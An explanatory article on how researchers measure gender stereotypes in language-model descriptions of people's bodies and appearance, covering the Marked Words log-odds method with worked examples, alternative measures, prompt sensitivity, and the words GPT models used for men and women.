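# Gender stereotypes in how language models describe men's and women's bodies and appearance

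## What is a gender stereotype in a model's description of a person?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text on request, and people often ask it to describe a person. These descriptions contain gender stereotypes when they portray women's and men's bodies, faces, hair, grooming and clothes differently in ways that match common beliefs about women and men. Researchers study these stereotypes by collecting many descriptions and comparing the physical descriptors, the words and phrases about how someone looks.

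*Marked Personas* (Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, 2023) quotes from two descriptions written by GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. A Black woman's includes the sentence "My full, lush lips form a warm and inviting smile," and a Black man's includes "I stand at a tall 6'2" with a strong, athletic build." The woman's sentence is about her full lips and welcoming smile, while the man's gives his height and an athletic physique. Both descriptions mention strength, but the man's is in his body, while the woman's is in her eyes and in the generations of women before her. Two sentences prove little about a model, and the researchers chose these as illustrations. They quoted the man's because "tall" and "athletic" are on a list of stereotypes about Black people, so it reflects race as well as gender.

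### How a model comes to write a persona

Given the text so far, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats until the description is finished. Because the tokens are drawn at random, the same request can describe a different person each time. If "delicate" has a somewhat higher probability after a request for a woman than after the same request for a man, the model will describe women as delicate more often, even though nobody wrote a rule telling it to.

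A base model has only learned to predict text. Asked to describe a woman, it may well continue with a second request or with a page that looks like a school exercise. An instruction-tuned model, like the familiar chat assistants, has had further training to follow requests. Cheng and colleagues note that for some versions of GPT, this training used demonstrations that people had written and samples that people had rated. The same researchers could not get a coherent description of a single person from OPT or BLOOM, two openly released base models.

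A short text that portrays one imagined individual from a named group is usually called a persona, whether a model or a person wrote it. The prompt can be as simple as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." Product designers were already using the word for the hypothetical customer they design for, and linguists use it for a self that a speaker constructs in the moment.

Outside the laboratory, such texts appear in fiction, since creative writing is a popular use of language models. Developers also need invented users for testing their products. The 72 model-written personas in *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) come from a prompt for a "realistic user persona" with 15 attributes, from name and gender to pet and exercise habits. None of the 15 is a physical feature, so a profile of this type may not mention looks. Social scientists experiment with synthetic populations, groups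 of invented people who can stand in for survey respondents. For *The Personality Trap* (2026), researchers gave models only the answers to a personality test and had them write a profile of the person behind the answers, including gender.

Image descriptions are a different case because the picture shows a real person. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (Wan, 2026) summarises recent work on fairness and accessibility as recommending visible details, such as "short hair" or "a defined jawline", in place of guessed labels such as "she". A reader can check those details against the photograph. An imagined woman has no photograph, so calling her petite is neither true nor false, and any stereotype has to show in some way other than inaccuracy.

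### What makes a description stereotypical

A gender stereotype is a widely shared belief that links a trait to women or to men as a group. The United Nations definition that Luxembourg's Ministry of Culture quotes in *Stereotypes* covers beliefs about the attributes and roles that "are or ought to be" those of women and men. It therefore includes both the belief that women are small and the belief that a woman should put effort into her appearance.

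Lawyers distinguish a stereotype from its use. *Judicial Gender Stereotyping and Women's Access to Justice* (Birga, 2015), a presentation from the UN human rights office, uses "stereotype" for the belief and "stereotyping" for applying it to an individual. The European Union's gender equality institute, EIGE, adds that stereotyping ascribes traits to a person solely because of their sex or gender. Personas meet this condition too easily, because if the whole request is "Describe a woman", her gender is the only thing the model has to go on. But the model has to include some details, and one that would have been just as likely for a man, such as brown eyes, involves no stereotyping. The relevant details are those whose probability changes with the gender in the request.

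A single persona is therefore poor evidence of a stereotype. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) defines a stereotyping utterance as one that treats the members of a group as alike and as different from another group, with the shared feature serving as a sign of genuine membership. Its example is the sweeping claim "Gay men are not very masculine." A persona rarely contains such a claim. It may describe one petite woman, which could be accurate because some women are petite. The pattern appears only when someone reads a hundred such texts and finds that nearly all the women are petite and none of the men are.

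Researchers disagree about whether a belief must do some social damage to count as a stereotype. Many psychologists require only that people believe a group has or lacks some attribute. Cheng and colleagues also require the association to reinforce an existing social hierarchy. Corvi and colleagues let stereotyping be negative, neutral or positive in tone, and include cases that glorify a group. The definition a researcher chooses affects what they count. Most people link beards with men, with good reason, so "beard" easily meets the psychologists' definition. It less clearly meets Cheng and colleagues' definition, because it is hard to say which hierarchy the association reinforces.

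International law has moved towards a broad reading of "gender stereotype". *CEDAW at 45* (Ortego, 2026) reports that the UN committee on discrimination against women adopted a general recommendation on gender stereotypes in October 2026. The March draft, *CEDAW General Recommendation No. 41 on Dismantling Gender Stereotypes* (CEDAW Committee, 2026), refers to representations that give a "simplified, selective, or false picture" of women's and men's lives. "Selective" is the useful word for physical description, because the choice of details can slant a text even when every detail is accurate.

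### Average differences, mentions and praise

Men are taller than women on average, so a model that describes them that way is not in itself showing a stereotype. Its descriptions should be compared with the base rate, which is how common a feature really is in a group. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 15 in 100 men in some country are at least six feet tall, but 70 in 100 of the men a model describes are. The model then greatly overstates how common tall men are, even though it is right that men tend to be taller than women. A model can also misrepresent how much height varies within each group. Many women are taller than many men, and a set of descriptions with no tall women misses this even if the average heights of both groups are correct. The comparison should also account for differences in height between countries and age groups, and for the possibility that "tall" means tall for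 a woman.

Nearly all men and women have other features, such as jaws, lips and eyelashes, so base rates can't explain a difference in how often a model mentions them. If a model mentioned lips in most of its texts about women and hardly ever in those about men, the gap would come from what the model includes in a description, not from any fact about bodies. The descriptions of women might be accurate, but that wouldn't explain the gap, because men have lips too. Few readers would notice the omission in a single text, since a sentence that gives a man's height as 6'2" seems complete without a mention of his mouth. Detecting the pattern requires a count over many texts.

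A difference in evaluation is harder to establish. Height can be measured, but "lush" and "beautiful" are judgments, and no census records what share of women are beautiful, so there is no such figure to check a model's output against. Two sets of texts could mention hair equally often and at realistic lengths, yet still differ in evaluation because women's hair is "luscious" and men's is "neat". "Strong" can describe how much a man is able to lift or simply express approval of him. Even "a tall 6'2"" combines a height that is more common among men, a decision to mention height, and probably some admiration. A researcher who only counts the word "tall" cannot separate these.

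People disagree about whether a flattering word can cause representational harm, which *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) defines as damage to a social group's standing through the way a system portrays it. The paper distinguishes this from allocative harm, which concerns resources and opportunities.

### Marked and unmarked groups

Markedness, an idea from grammar, is one explanation for why writers, human or machine, mention different things about women and men. The English plural is marked because it carries an extra "-s", and the singular is unmarked. Linguists and anthropologists extended the idea to social groups. People treat an unmarked group as the default and see no need to label it, while they name a marked group and describe it as departing from that default. For example, "woman doctor" is a familiar phrase, but "man doctor" is not. American texts likewise tend to mention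 a person's race only when the person is not white.

Bailey, Williams and Cimpian (2022), in *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men*, found that in over 630 billion words of web text, words for people in general, such as "someone" and "humanity", are more similar in use to words for men than to words for women. To measure this, they used an algorithm that turns each word into a list of 300 numbers, called an embedding, that summarises the contexts in which the word occurs. The similarity of two words is the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 if they occur in identical contexts and 0 if their contexts are unrelated.

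The study's *Supplementary online materials* give an average similarity of 0.16 between the words for people and the words for men, and 0.14 for women. The difference is nearly half a standard deviation, a medium-sized effect by the usual conventions. It held up with a second set of embeddings and when the researchers removed words like "he" that writers sometimes use for anyone. Word frequency is unlikely to explain the difference, because the researchers found no significant gap in how often the web text used words for men and words for women.

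Bailey and colleagues' findings on personality traits are more relevant to descriptions. Words for women were closer to traits that raters thought typical of women, such as "compassionate", than to traits they thought typical of men. Words for men were about equally close to both. In this body of text, then, women are associated with a narrower and more typically feminine range of qualities than men are.

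It is uncertain how far this applies to bodies, because nearly all the traits describe character. Only a few could describe a body. All three raters rated "strong" as typical of men and "soft" as typical of women, but they did not unanimously assign "attractive" or "sexy" to either.

If markedness applies, descriptions of women should dwell on whatever sets them apart from the default person. Cheng and colleagues interpret some of the words in their personas this way, arguing that "petite" and "curvy" have meaning only in relation to an unstated norm, which in their analysis is white. Their experiment differs somewhat from everyday description, though, because the prompts state gender for men as well as women, so neither is unmarked in the prompt itself. The researchers acknowledge this, and also that they had to decide beforehand which groups to treat as the default. They chose "white" and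 "man", based on earlier research on English web text. The default could be different in another setting. For example, people tend to mention a nurse's gender when the nurse is a man.

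## How do researchers find the words that separate descriptions of women from descriptions of men?

Researchers' main method is to have a model write many personas of women and of men, count every word in both sets, and keep the words whose frequencies differ by more than chance would explain. Cheng and colleagues call their version Marked Words, after the idea of markedness. It doesn't require a predefined list of stereotypes, so it can find words that nobody thought to look for.

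### Collecting and counting the texts

Cheng and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to portray people from 15 groups, one for each combination of five races or ethnicities and three genders (man, woman and nonbinary). Their six prompts ranged from simply asking for a description of such a person to asking for a paragraph that would convince readers a member of the group had written it. Each model wrote 15 personas per prompt for each group, or 90 per group, for a total of 2,700 across both models. Each model therefore produced 450 personas of women and 450 of men. The researchers collected the GPT-3.5 texts in December 2022 and the rest in May 2023.

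The count records how often each word appears in each set of personas, regardless of word order. It treats "grace", "graceful" and "gracefully" as separate words.

Simple ways of comparing two such tables can pick out the wrong words. *Fightin' Words* (Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, 2008) showed this with US Senate speeches on abortion and supplied the formula that Marked Words uses. Subtracting one party's rate from the other's put "to" among the most Democratic words and "the" among the most Republican ones, because the rates of very common words differ by large amounts through chance alone. Ratios instead exaggerate differences in rare words. The odds of a Republican using some form of "baby" were 5.4 times a Democrat's, which is informative, but the odds of a Republican using "April" were 7.4 times a Democrat's. Words that only one party used had an infinite ratio.

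### The formula and a worked example

The odds of a word are its number of occurrences divided by the number of all other words in the text. To get the log-odds ratio, researchers divide the word's odds in one set of texts by its odds in the other and take the logarithm. If they divide the odds in descriptions of women by the odds in descriptions of men, the result is positive for words more common in the women's descriptions, negative for words more common in the men's, and zero for words equally common in both.

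Monroe and colleagues take word counts from a body of background text, which shows how common each word is in general, and add them to the counts for both sets of personas. This brings each word's rates in the two sets closer together, and a word missing from one set no longer has an infinite ratio. The added counts are called an informative Dirichlet prior. "Informative" means that common words get larger added counts than rare ones, and Dirichlet is the name of the underlying probability distribution.

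For any one word, let $y_f$ and $y_m$ be its counts in the texts about women and men, and $n_f$ and $n_m$ the total numbers of words in those texts. Let $a$ be the word's count in the prior and $a_0$ the prior's total number of words. The log-odds ratio is then

$$\delta = \log\frac{y_f + a}{n_f + a_0 - y_f - a} \;-\; \log\frac{y_m + a}{n_m + a_0 - y_m - a}$$

The next step is to divide by the standard error, which estimates how much this number would vary by chance from one sample of texts to another:

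$$z = \frac{\delta}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{y_f + a} + \dfrac{1}{y_m + a}}}$$

Marked Words keeps a word if z is above 1.96. If the word's underlying rate is the same in both sets of texts, z falls outside the range −1.96 to 1.96 about 5 per cent of the time.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 10,000 words about women, 10,000 about men and 10,000 in the prior.

| Word | Count, women | Count, men | Count, prior | Log-odds ratio | z |
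|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| petite | 40 | 2 | 5 | 1.86 | 4.6 |
| tall | 22 | 30 | 5 | −0.26 | −1.0 |
| willowy | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1.39 | 1.2 |
| and | 450 | 400 | 425 | 0.06 | 1.3 |

With the prior added, "petite" has 45 occurrences against 19,955 other words on the women's side, and 7 against 19,993 on the men's. The logarithm of the ratio between those odds is about 1.86. The standard error is the square root of 1/45 + 1/7, or about 0.41, so z is about 4.6, which is high enough to keep the word. "Tall" is more common in the men's texts, but its z of about 1.0 in that direction is well below the cutoff. "And" has the largest difference in raw counts, 50 compared with 38 for "petite", but its z is only 1.3. "Willowy" occurs three times in the women's texts and never in the men's, but three occurrences are too few to keep it.

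The size of the prior matters as well as its content. Without any prior, the odds of "petite" are 20 times as high for women as for men, and with the prior in the table, about 6.4 times as high. If the prior had the same mix of words but were ten times as long, z would fall to about 3.2. At a hundred times the length, z would be about 1.2, and "petite" would drop off the list.

Researchers also differ in where they get the prior. Monroe and colleagues took theirs from Senate speeches on all topics, and Cheng and colleagues used the other texts in their dataset. *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (2025), a study of model-written stories about caste and religion, pooled all its stories. Pooling uses the same texts both as evidence and as part of the prior. Monroe and colleagues acknowledged a little of this overlap in their own work but argued that nearly all of their prior came from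 other speeches. That argument is weaker when the prior comes mostly from the texts being compared.

Xu, Potka and Thomo (2026), in *Gender and Race Bias in Consumer Product Recommendations by Large Language Models*, print a version of the formula that differs from the original. They divide the prior's counts by their total, so the whole prior amounts to one extra word and barely pulls the rates together. They also add 0.5 to the counts when they compute the standard error but not when they compute the log-odds ratio. In their worked example, about the word "rice" in recommendations for Asian women, they calculate a log-odds ratio of 3.774, then switch to 3.422 and report a z of 2.28. The original formula, applied to the same word counts with the combined texts as the prior, gives a z of about 1.6, so "rice" would miss the cutoff.

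### Groups defined by both race and gender

For a group such as Asian women, Cheng and colleagues compare that group's personas separately with all the White personas and with all the men, and keep only the words that distinguish the group in both comparisons. A single comparison with White men would mix differences of race with differences of gender. Using two comparisons is meant to isolate what is distinctive about the combination of race and gender.

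A word can pass both tests without being specific to Asian women, because the White personas include White women and the men include Asian men. "Her" is on the list for Asian women, although it is just as common in descriptions of other women. It passes the test against the White personas because only a third of those portray women. A stereotype about women in general could get onto the list in the same way. To show that "delicate", for example, is specific to Asian women, a researcher would have to compare descriptions of them directly with descriptions of White women and of Asian men.

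### Other ways to compare the texts

A simple odds ratio is easier to read than z. *Who Gets Which Message?* (Islam, 2026) used one to compare climate change messages that models wrote for men and for women. In Islam's example, "driven" makes up 25 of 500 adjectives in messages to men and 10 of 600 in messages to women. Adding 1 to the counts, to avoid dividing by zero, gives an odds ratio of about 2.9. (Islam prints 2.47, which does not follow from these figures.) The ratio measures the size of a difference but not how easily chance could produce it. Counts of 5 in 100 and 2 in 120 would give a ratio of about 2.5, based on only seven occurrences of the word.

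Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far two sets of word frequencies lie from their average. With logarithms to base 2, it runs from 0 for identical frequencies to 1 for texts that share no words. Gallagher, Frank and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized Word Shift Graphs*, show how to split the total into contributions from single words. If a word makes up a share $p_f$ of the women's texts and $p_m$ of the men's, and $m$ is the average of the two, it contributes

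$$m\log_2\frac{1}{m} - \frac{1}{2}\left(p_f\log_2\frac{1}{p_f} + p_m\log_2\frac{1}{p_m}\right)$$

In the invented example, "petite" comes first, with a contribution of about 0.0015. "Willowy" comes second with 0.00015, and the measure has no significance test that would remove it. A word's contribution is never negative, so the figure for "tall" doesn't show whether the word was more frequent in descriptions of women or of men. The researcher has to check the frequencies for that.

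A classifier instead predicts the group from the words. Researchers usually use a support vector machine, which learns a weight for each word so that the weighted total separates one group's texts from the rest. The words with the largest weights are the most distinctive. Cheng and colleagues first removed pronouns and explicit mentions of gender and race, which would have made the task trivial. They then trained on 80 per cent of the personas and tested on the remainder. Accuracy averaged 96 per cent for GPT-4 and 92 per cent for GPT-3.5. For comparison, a classifier that always answers "no" would be right 93 per cent of the time when the target is one of 15 equally sized groups, and 67 per cent of the time when separating women from everyone else.

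Monroe and colleagues object that classifiers work backwards, predicting a speaker's party from the words when the party is already known and influences the choice of words. Likewise, a persona's gender is known and influences the words, because the researcher wrote it into the prompt. A classifier also needs only enough words to predict correctly. If "petite" and "delicate" nearly always occur together, it can put most of the weight on one and rank the other low, even though readers see both.

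Lexicon counts work well when researchers have chosen a specific question beforehand, such as whether stories mention appearance more often for girls than for boys. But they miss words that are not on the list, and a listed word may not have the meaning researchers assume. Cheng and colleagues tried a published list of stereotypes about Black people and found that GPT-3.5's White personas contained more of its words than the Black ones did. The model had called White people "tall" and "athletic" too. A total also doesn't show which words produced it, and Gallagher and colleagues warn that a few frequent words can change a whole score. An appearance score might rise simply because a model writes "hair" more often.

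Researchers can instead sort the model's own vocabulary by hand. *Analysing LLM Persona Generation and Fairness Interpretation in Polarised Geopolitical Contexts* (2026) divides all the appearance words that its models produced into nine categories, including grooming, injury and fatigue. This method covers every word, but the categories depend on judgment. For example, the paper puts "athletic" under body and age, but "strong" under resilience, along with "brave" and "stoic". A researcher who read "strong" as describing muscles would get different totals.

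Finally, researchers can use embeddings instead of written descriptions, as in Bailey and colleagues' study of web text. They look up which words lie closest to "women" and which to "men". This is quick and works for hundreds of groups, but it measures association, so a word can lie close to "women" without appearing in any description the model writes. Opposites such as "tall" and "short" also tend to occur in similar contexts, so their positions may not reliably show which one is associated with which group.

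Cheng and colleagues checked Marked Words against the classifier and the divergence, and the three methods picked out many of the same top words. The lists are therefore unlikely to be an accident of one formula. The agreement is weaker evidence against other problems, because all three methods count single words in the same texts. Cheng and colleagues also suggest that the results may overlap partly because the personas all come from similar prompts and so use similar wording.

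### What a list of words leaves out

A word's z depends on the amount of text as well as the size of the difference, so a small difference can have a high z. Suppose the researcher in the invented example collected ten times as much text of every kind and the rates stayed the same. The log-odds ratio for "tall" would still be 0.26 in the men's direction, but its z would rise from 1.0 to 3.2, and the word would join the men's list even though the model had not changed. A word list should therefore include each word's rates, or the share of personas that contain it, so that readers can tell a near-universal habit from a slight preference.

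Some words also pass the cutoff by chance. With a vocabulary of 2,000 words and no real differences, roughly 100 could pass. The formula makes this worse by treating every word as an independent draw, when a persona that mentions curls once is likely to mention them again. *Marked Pedagogies* (Tan, Phalen and Demszky, 2026), which applied Marked Words to feedback that models wrote on school essays, required at least 30 occurrences of a word as well as a significant z-score. Monroe and colleagues concede that their z-scores don't clearly separate words that matter from words that don't. For choosing a short list, they recommend a different prior that sets most differences to exactly zero, though it takes much more computation.

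A list of single words also doesn't show which noun each word described. Cheng and colleagues' list for men in GPT-4's personas contains both "short" and "tall", but "short" probably refers to hair. One of the GPT-3.5 personas in the same paper describes a White man who is "a bit tall" and whose hair is "usually kept short". A reader who took "short" to mean height would wrongly conclude that GPT-4 tends to describe men as short. "Medium" is also on the list and could describe a man's build, his height or the length of his hair.

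Counting pairs of neighbouring words helps because it keeps "short hair" together. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) applies the log-odds formula to word pairs from a set of 145,090 texts, though it compares the styles of different models rather than portrayals of women and men. A given pair is much rarer than the words in it, so a few hundred personas may not contain enough examples. Counting pairs also misses descriptions in which other words separate the two, as in "hair that he keeps short".

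### How often a feature comes up, and which end of it

Word lists can also conflate two properties of stereotypes that psychologists separate. In *Directionality and representativeness are differentiable components of stereotypes in large language models*, Nicolas and Caliskan (2024) define representativeness as how much of a group's stereotype concerns a given dimension, and direction as where the group falls on that dimension. They study warmth (friendliness and morality) and competence (ability and assertiveness). If people stereotype women as smart, assertive and warm, two of the three traits concern competence and one warmth, so competence is more representative, although the direction is high on both.

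Nicolas and Caliskan asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, to list characteristics that American culture associates with many social groups, and used dictionaries to score the answers. They also took the words closest to each group's name in SBERT, an embedding model. In ChatGPT's lists, warmth was more representative of women than of men, by 1.4 standard deviations. The difference in direction was not statistically significant.

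That second result is weak evidence of equality, because the gap in direction was a full standard deviation and only just missed significance (p = 0.056). The results for all the groups together are better evidence that the two measures are largely separate, since direction explained only about 3 to 6 per cent of the variation in representativeness across both models and both dimensions. However, the study did not test stereotypes about bodies. It used words for body parts only as a dimension that should be unrelated to warmth and competence.

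The same distinction applies to height. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 60 of 100 men's personas mention height, with 50 describing the man as tall and 10 as short. Of 100 women's personas, 12 mention height, with 10 describing the woman as tall and 2 as short. The direction is the same for both, since five in six personas that mention height describe the person as tall. But the model mostly leaves out women's height and mentions men's five times as often. A word count would therefore put "tall" on the men's list, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the model portrays women as shorter.

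Nicolas and Caliskan argue that many attempts to correct bias deal only with direction, for instance by adding examples that contradict the stereotype. In the height example, adding a few short men would change the direction but not the main difference. A fuller analysis would report how many personas mention each feature and, of those, how many name each end of it, such as tall or short.

### How far the results depend on the prompt

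A model's answers depend on the wording of the request, so a word list describes how the model responds to the particular prompts used. Cheng and colleagues found no statistically significant differences in the distribution of top words across their six prompts, and pooled the results. But all six prompts explicitly state the person's race and gender, so they vary less than requests in ordinary use.

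Later studies found that the word lists were less stable. Tan and colleagues compared the top words from feedback on two essay assignments, one on community service and one on a supposed face on Mars. When the prompt gave the student's race or gender, the two lists shared only 24 to 38 per cent of their words. When it gave a description such as low achievement or lack of motivation, they shared 63 to 72 per cent. The researchers counted only exact matches, and many of the other words were near-synonyms, so the themes varied less than the words. The lists became stable at 300 to 600 essays per condition. Cheng and colleagues' 450 personas per gender are within that range, but their 90 for each combination of race and gender are well below it. Personas are a different kind of text, however, so the comparison is only approximate.

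In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) varied how the prompt introduces the person. They combined three formats (direct instruction, third person and a mock interview) with three ways of signalling identity: a phrase such as "a Hispanic woman", a survey-style label, or a title and surname such as "Ms. Garcia". Five openly available models wrote self-descriptions and social media profiles for 15 groups. The interview format and the names produced less stereotyped portrayals than the alternatives. One of their measures was the number of marked words, which they treat with caution because a marked word need not be a stereotype. Even so, a study that used only the prompt "Describe a Hispanic woman" would probably have overstated how stereotyped the same model's descriptions are when the prompt calls her "Ms. Garcia".

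Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, ask whether models behave differently when a prompt looks like a test for gender bias. They start with a physical attribute, such as a moustache or long hair, instead of a gender. Each prompt mentions a person with that attribute, and the researchers record the probabilities that the model gives to "he", "she" and "they". Some prompts contain an explicit instruction, while others are plain text to continue. Some versions mention gender, and in these, "The word that immediately comes to mind" becomes "The gendered pronoun that immediately comes to mind".

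To compare two versions, Gao and Kreiss add up the absolute changes in the three probabilities and halve the total. If "he" falls from 0.6 to 0.3, "they" rises from 0.1 to 0.4 and "she" stays at 0.3, the score is 0.3. Scores range from 0 (no change) to 1 (a complete change). Across six openly available models, most averages were around 0.5, meaning that about half the probability moved. Gao and Kreiss read this more loosely, as a different choice of pronoun in about half the cases. Mentioning gender usually had more effect than adding an instruction, except in Llama-3.1-8B.

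When the prompt looked more like a test, "they" consistently became more common and "he" less common, while the change in "she" varied from model to model. Part of any shift could come from the change in the question, since asking for a "gendered pronoun" is different from asking for a word. But asking for a gendered pronoun should, if anything, discourage "they", so the rise in "they" needs another explanation. Gao and Kreiss suggest that models have learned from their training data how people write when the subject is bias. They explicitly do not claim that the models recognise a test.

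The scoring method also mattered. Making a model choose one pronoun exaggerated the shifts compared with reading its probabilities, because a small change in probability can change which word the model chooses. Gao and Kreiss also reworded the prompts in two existing tests of gender bias to make gender more prominent. The bias scores changed significantly and in some cases reversed.

These results concern pronouns, so they don't show that the use of words like "petite" or "jawline" would also vary with the prompt. But they do raise a problem for persona studies, which nearly always name the gender and so use prompts similar to those that changed pronoun use most. A model might describe a woman differently in a story when the prompt doesn't mention gender. Gao and Kreiss recommend using many different prompts and reporting the range of results. A Marked Words study can do this by counting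 words separately for each prompt before pooling the data.

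## Which words do models use for men's and women's bodies?

In the study that introduced Marked Words, Cheng and colleagues found that OpenAI's models of 2022 and 2023 described men mainly by their build, beards, jaws and height, and women by their beauty, grace, curves and long hair. But in the full word lists, words for strength appear for women as well as men, and some familiar words for women, such as "petite", may be there largely because of descriptions of one ethnic group.

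### The lists from three models

The main study used the text-davinci-003 version of GPT-3.5. The researchers capped GPT-4's answers at 150 tokens, a little over 100 words, and GPT-3.5's at 256. They took their racial categories from an earlier study of American stereotypes about men and women, and added non-binary people to the two genders it covered.

The paper's appendix also has lists for ChatGPT, then a GPT-3.5 model adapted for conversation. ChatGPT mostly refused four of the six prompts, so its lists come from the other two. Both require the model to convey the person's identity without stating it. A model that can't write "I am an Asian woman" has to rely on details that suggest this, and Cheng and colleagues concede that one of the two prompts arguably encourages stereotypes. ChatGPT's lists are therefore weaker evidence about ordinary requests than the other models' lists.

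The table sorts words from the three models' lists by theme, leaving out pronouns and words with no clear theme. Some of the words could go under a different heading.

| Group | Theme | On all three models' lists | On one or two lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Build | build, broad, muscular, athletic | physique, strong, sturdy, well-built, lean |
| Men | Height | tall | height, feet |
| Men | Face | jawline | jaw, chiseled, angular, square |
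| Men | Hair and grooming | beard | trimmed, neatly, well-groomed, mustache, clean-shaven, cropped, stubble |
| Men | Clothes | none | shirt, jeans, button-up, collared, leather, shoes, keffiyeh, thobe |
| Men | Sport | sports, playing | soccer, basketball, fishing |
| Women | Beauty | beauty, beautiful | stunning, radiant, captivating, luscious |
| Women | Grace | grace, graceful | elegant, elegance, poise |
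| Women | Softness and size | petite, delicate | soft, silky, smooth, gentle, slender |
| Women | Figure | figure, curves | curvy, curvaceous, hips, waist |
| Women | Hair | long | cascades, waves, flowing, falls, voluminous, braids, bun |
| Women | Face | none | lips, lashes, cheeks, almond-shaped |
| Women | Clothes and jewellery | hijab, colorful | jewelry, dresses, abaya, makeup, gold |

Nine words for men and twelve for women appear in the results for all three models. These counts exclude pronouns, "man" and "a" for men, and pronouns, "woman", "women" and "Latina" for women. One of the twelve, "natural", could describe hair, beauty or a manner. The shared words are the most reliable results because they don't depend on one model. But all three models came from the same company, and two were versions of GPT-3.5, so their agreement doesn't show that other companies' models would use the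 same words.

The clearest difference that base rates can't explain is in the words for faces. "Jawline" is on every list for men and none for women, while "lips" and "lashes" are on GPT-4's and ChatGPT's lists for women and on none for men.

The models describe both men's and women's hair, but in different words. GPT-4 describes men's hair or beards as "trimmed", "cropped" and "groomed", which suggests upkeep. In its descriptions of women, hair "cascades", "falls" and is "flowing" or "loose". The women's list also contains "shoulders", even though broad shoulders are stereotypically male. This is probably because women's hair is described as falling past their shoulders, since "down", "past" and "back" are on the same list.

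The women's lists also contain more judgments, such as "stunning", "captivating" and "elegant". Most of the words on the men's lists name something an observer could check, such as a beard, a pair of jeans or a height in feet, though a few are judgments, including "distinguished" and perhaps "chiseled". "Handsome", the counterpart to "beautiful", is on none of the men's lists, which suggests that the models seldom used it.

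GPT-4's list for women is almost entirely about appearance. Apart from pronouns and labels, "resilient" is the only word that clearly isn't. The list for men covers activities as well as appearance, and includes "sports", "soccer", "work" and "weekends". The cap on length may explain part of this difference. If GPT-4 tended to describe a woman's looks first and at greater length, the cap would have cut off whatever came next.

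The other two models used more words about women's personalities and activities. GPT-3.5's list for women includes "independent", "capable", "passionate" and "mother", and ChatGPT's includes "yoga", "reading", "recipes" and "intelligent". For men, GPT-3.5's list includes "friendly", "easygoing" and "fishing". These models described women by more than their bodies, but the hobbies and traits they listed still fit familiar gender stereotypes.

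### What the men's list compares

Cheng and colleagues compare each marked group with a default group. But they also print word lists for the two default groups, men and White people, without explaining which texts they used for comparison.

Which words count as distinctive of men depends on whether the researchers compared men's personas with women's alone or with women's and non-binary people's together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that all three sets of texts are the same length, and that "tall" occurs 60 times for men, 50 times for women and never for non-binary people. The word is 1.2 times as frequent for men as for women, which could easily be chance. But it is 2.4 times as frequent for men as for the other two groups combined, so it would probably join the list in that comparison. A reader would then conclude that the model reserves "tall" for men, when it had used the word nearly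 as often for women.

This doubt is smaller for words such as "beard" and "muscular", which few people would expect in descriptions of women, than for "casual", "medium" and "work".

GPT-4's lists for women and non-binary people both include "beautiful", "colorful" and "flowing". This can happen because the method compares each of these groups with men. So these words are not specific to women, and they may be on the lists because GPT-4 tends not to use them for men.

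Markedness predicts more distinctive words for women than for men, and the number of words on each list is a rough test of this. GPT-4's lists for men and women each contain 67 words. GPT-3.5's contain 38 for men and 35 for women. Only ChatGPT's lists fit the prediction, with 31 words for men and 85 for women. The length of a list also depends on the comparison and on how much text there is, so the counts aren't conclusive. But they give little support to the idea that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 described men as a default without distinctive features, since both models gave men distinctive bodies, clothes and grooming habits.

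### Beauty and strength

"Beauty" and "beautiful" are on every list for women and on none for men. The lists link men with strength less clearly.

The second half is only partly right. "Strong" is on GPT-4's list for men but not on GPT-3.5's or ChatGPT's. It is also on GPT-4's lists for Black, Latine (a gender-neutral form of "Latino") and Middle Eastern people, each of which covers all three genders. "Strength" is on all three models' lists for Black women and on ChatGPT's list for women as a whole. "Resilient" is on GPT-4's and GPT-3.5's lists for women, and "independent" is on GPT-3.5's and ChatGPT's.

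Cheng and colleagues' classifier relied partly on words about the body to recognise GPT-3.5's descriptions of women and men. Its ten most useful words for women included "petite" and "figure", along with "independent" and "resilient". For men, they included "tall", "muscular", "beard" and "physique".

Models describe men as physically strong, with muscles, broad frames and athletic builds, and women as strong in character, usually in the face of hardship. The words "muscular" and "athletic" appear on no list for women. In one GPT-3.5 persona, a Black woman writes that she comes from "a long line of warrior women". She praises the beauty of her skin but says almost nothing else about her body, not even her height, build or face. She writes mainly about courage, struggle and social justice.

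The same prompt produced a description of a White man that starts with his skin, hair and eyes, then gives his height as about six feet. He has "an athletic physique with broad shoulders and a slender waist". "Slender" is on two of the lists for women, so a word that distinguishes women as a group can still occur in a man's description. The rest of his persona covers walks with his dog, the guitar and his work ethic. The man's body gets more attention than the woman's in these two texts. They are only two examples, but they show why a list of words for women in general doesn't predict what a model will write about a particular woman.

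Cheng and colleagues note that GPT-3.5 uses "independent" for women and not for men. They don't see this as a good sign, and suspect that an attempt to counter stereotypes may explain it. Calling someone independent is informative mainly if readers might have expected otherwise, so the word can remind them of the old belief that women are dependent. The word lists can't confirm this interpretation, and a reader could equally see the word as ordinary praise that the model should have given to men too.

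GPT-3.5's list of words for women also includes "afraid", but this doesn't necessarily reflect a stereotype of timid women, because the count ignores negation. In the paper's example of an Asian woman, she says that she is "never afraid to face obstacles head-on". The White man says he is not afraid to speak his mind, so the phrase also appears in men's personas, though presumably less often.

The other words on GPT-4's list for men support reading "short" as a description of hair, since they include "cropped", "closely" and "kept".

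### How race changes the picture

The lists for women and men each combine people of five races or ethnicities. Each model wrote 90 personas of women from each group, so a word it used for only one group can still reach the list for all women. If a model mentioned a hijab in every persona of a Middle Eastern woman and in no others, the word would occur at least 90 times for women and never for men, which would easily be enough to put it on the list. "Hijab" is on all three women's lists, and GPT-4's list for men includes the keffiyeh (a headscarf) and the thobe (a long robe), both traditional Middle Eastern men's clothing.

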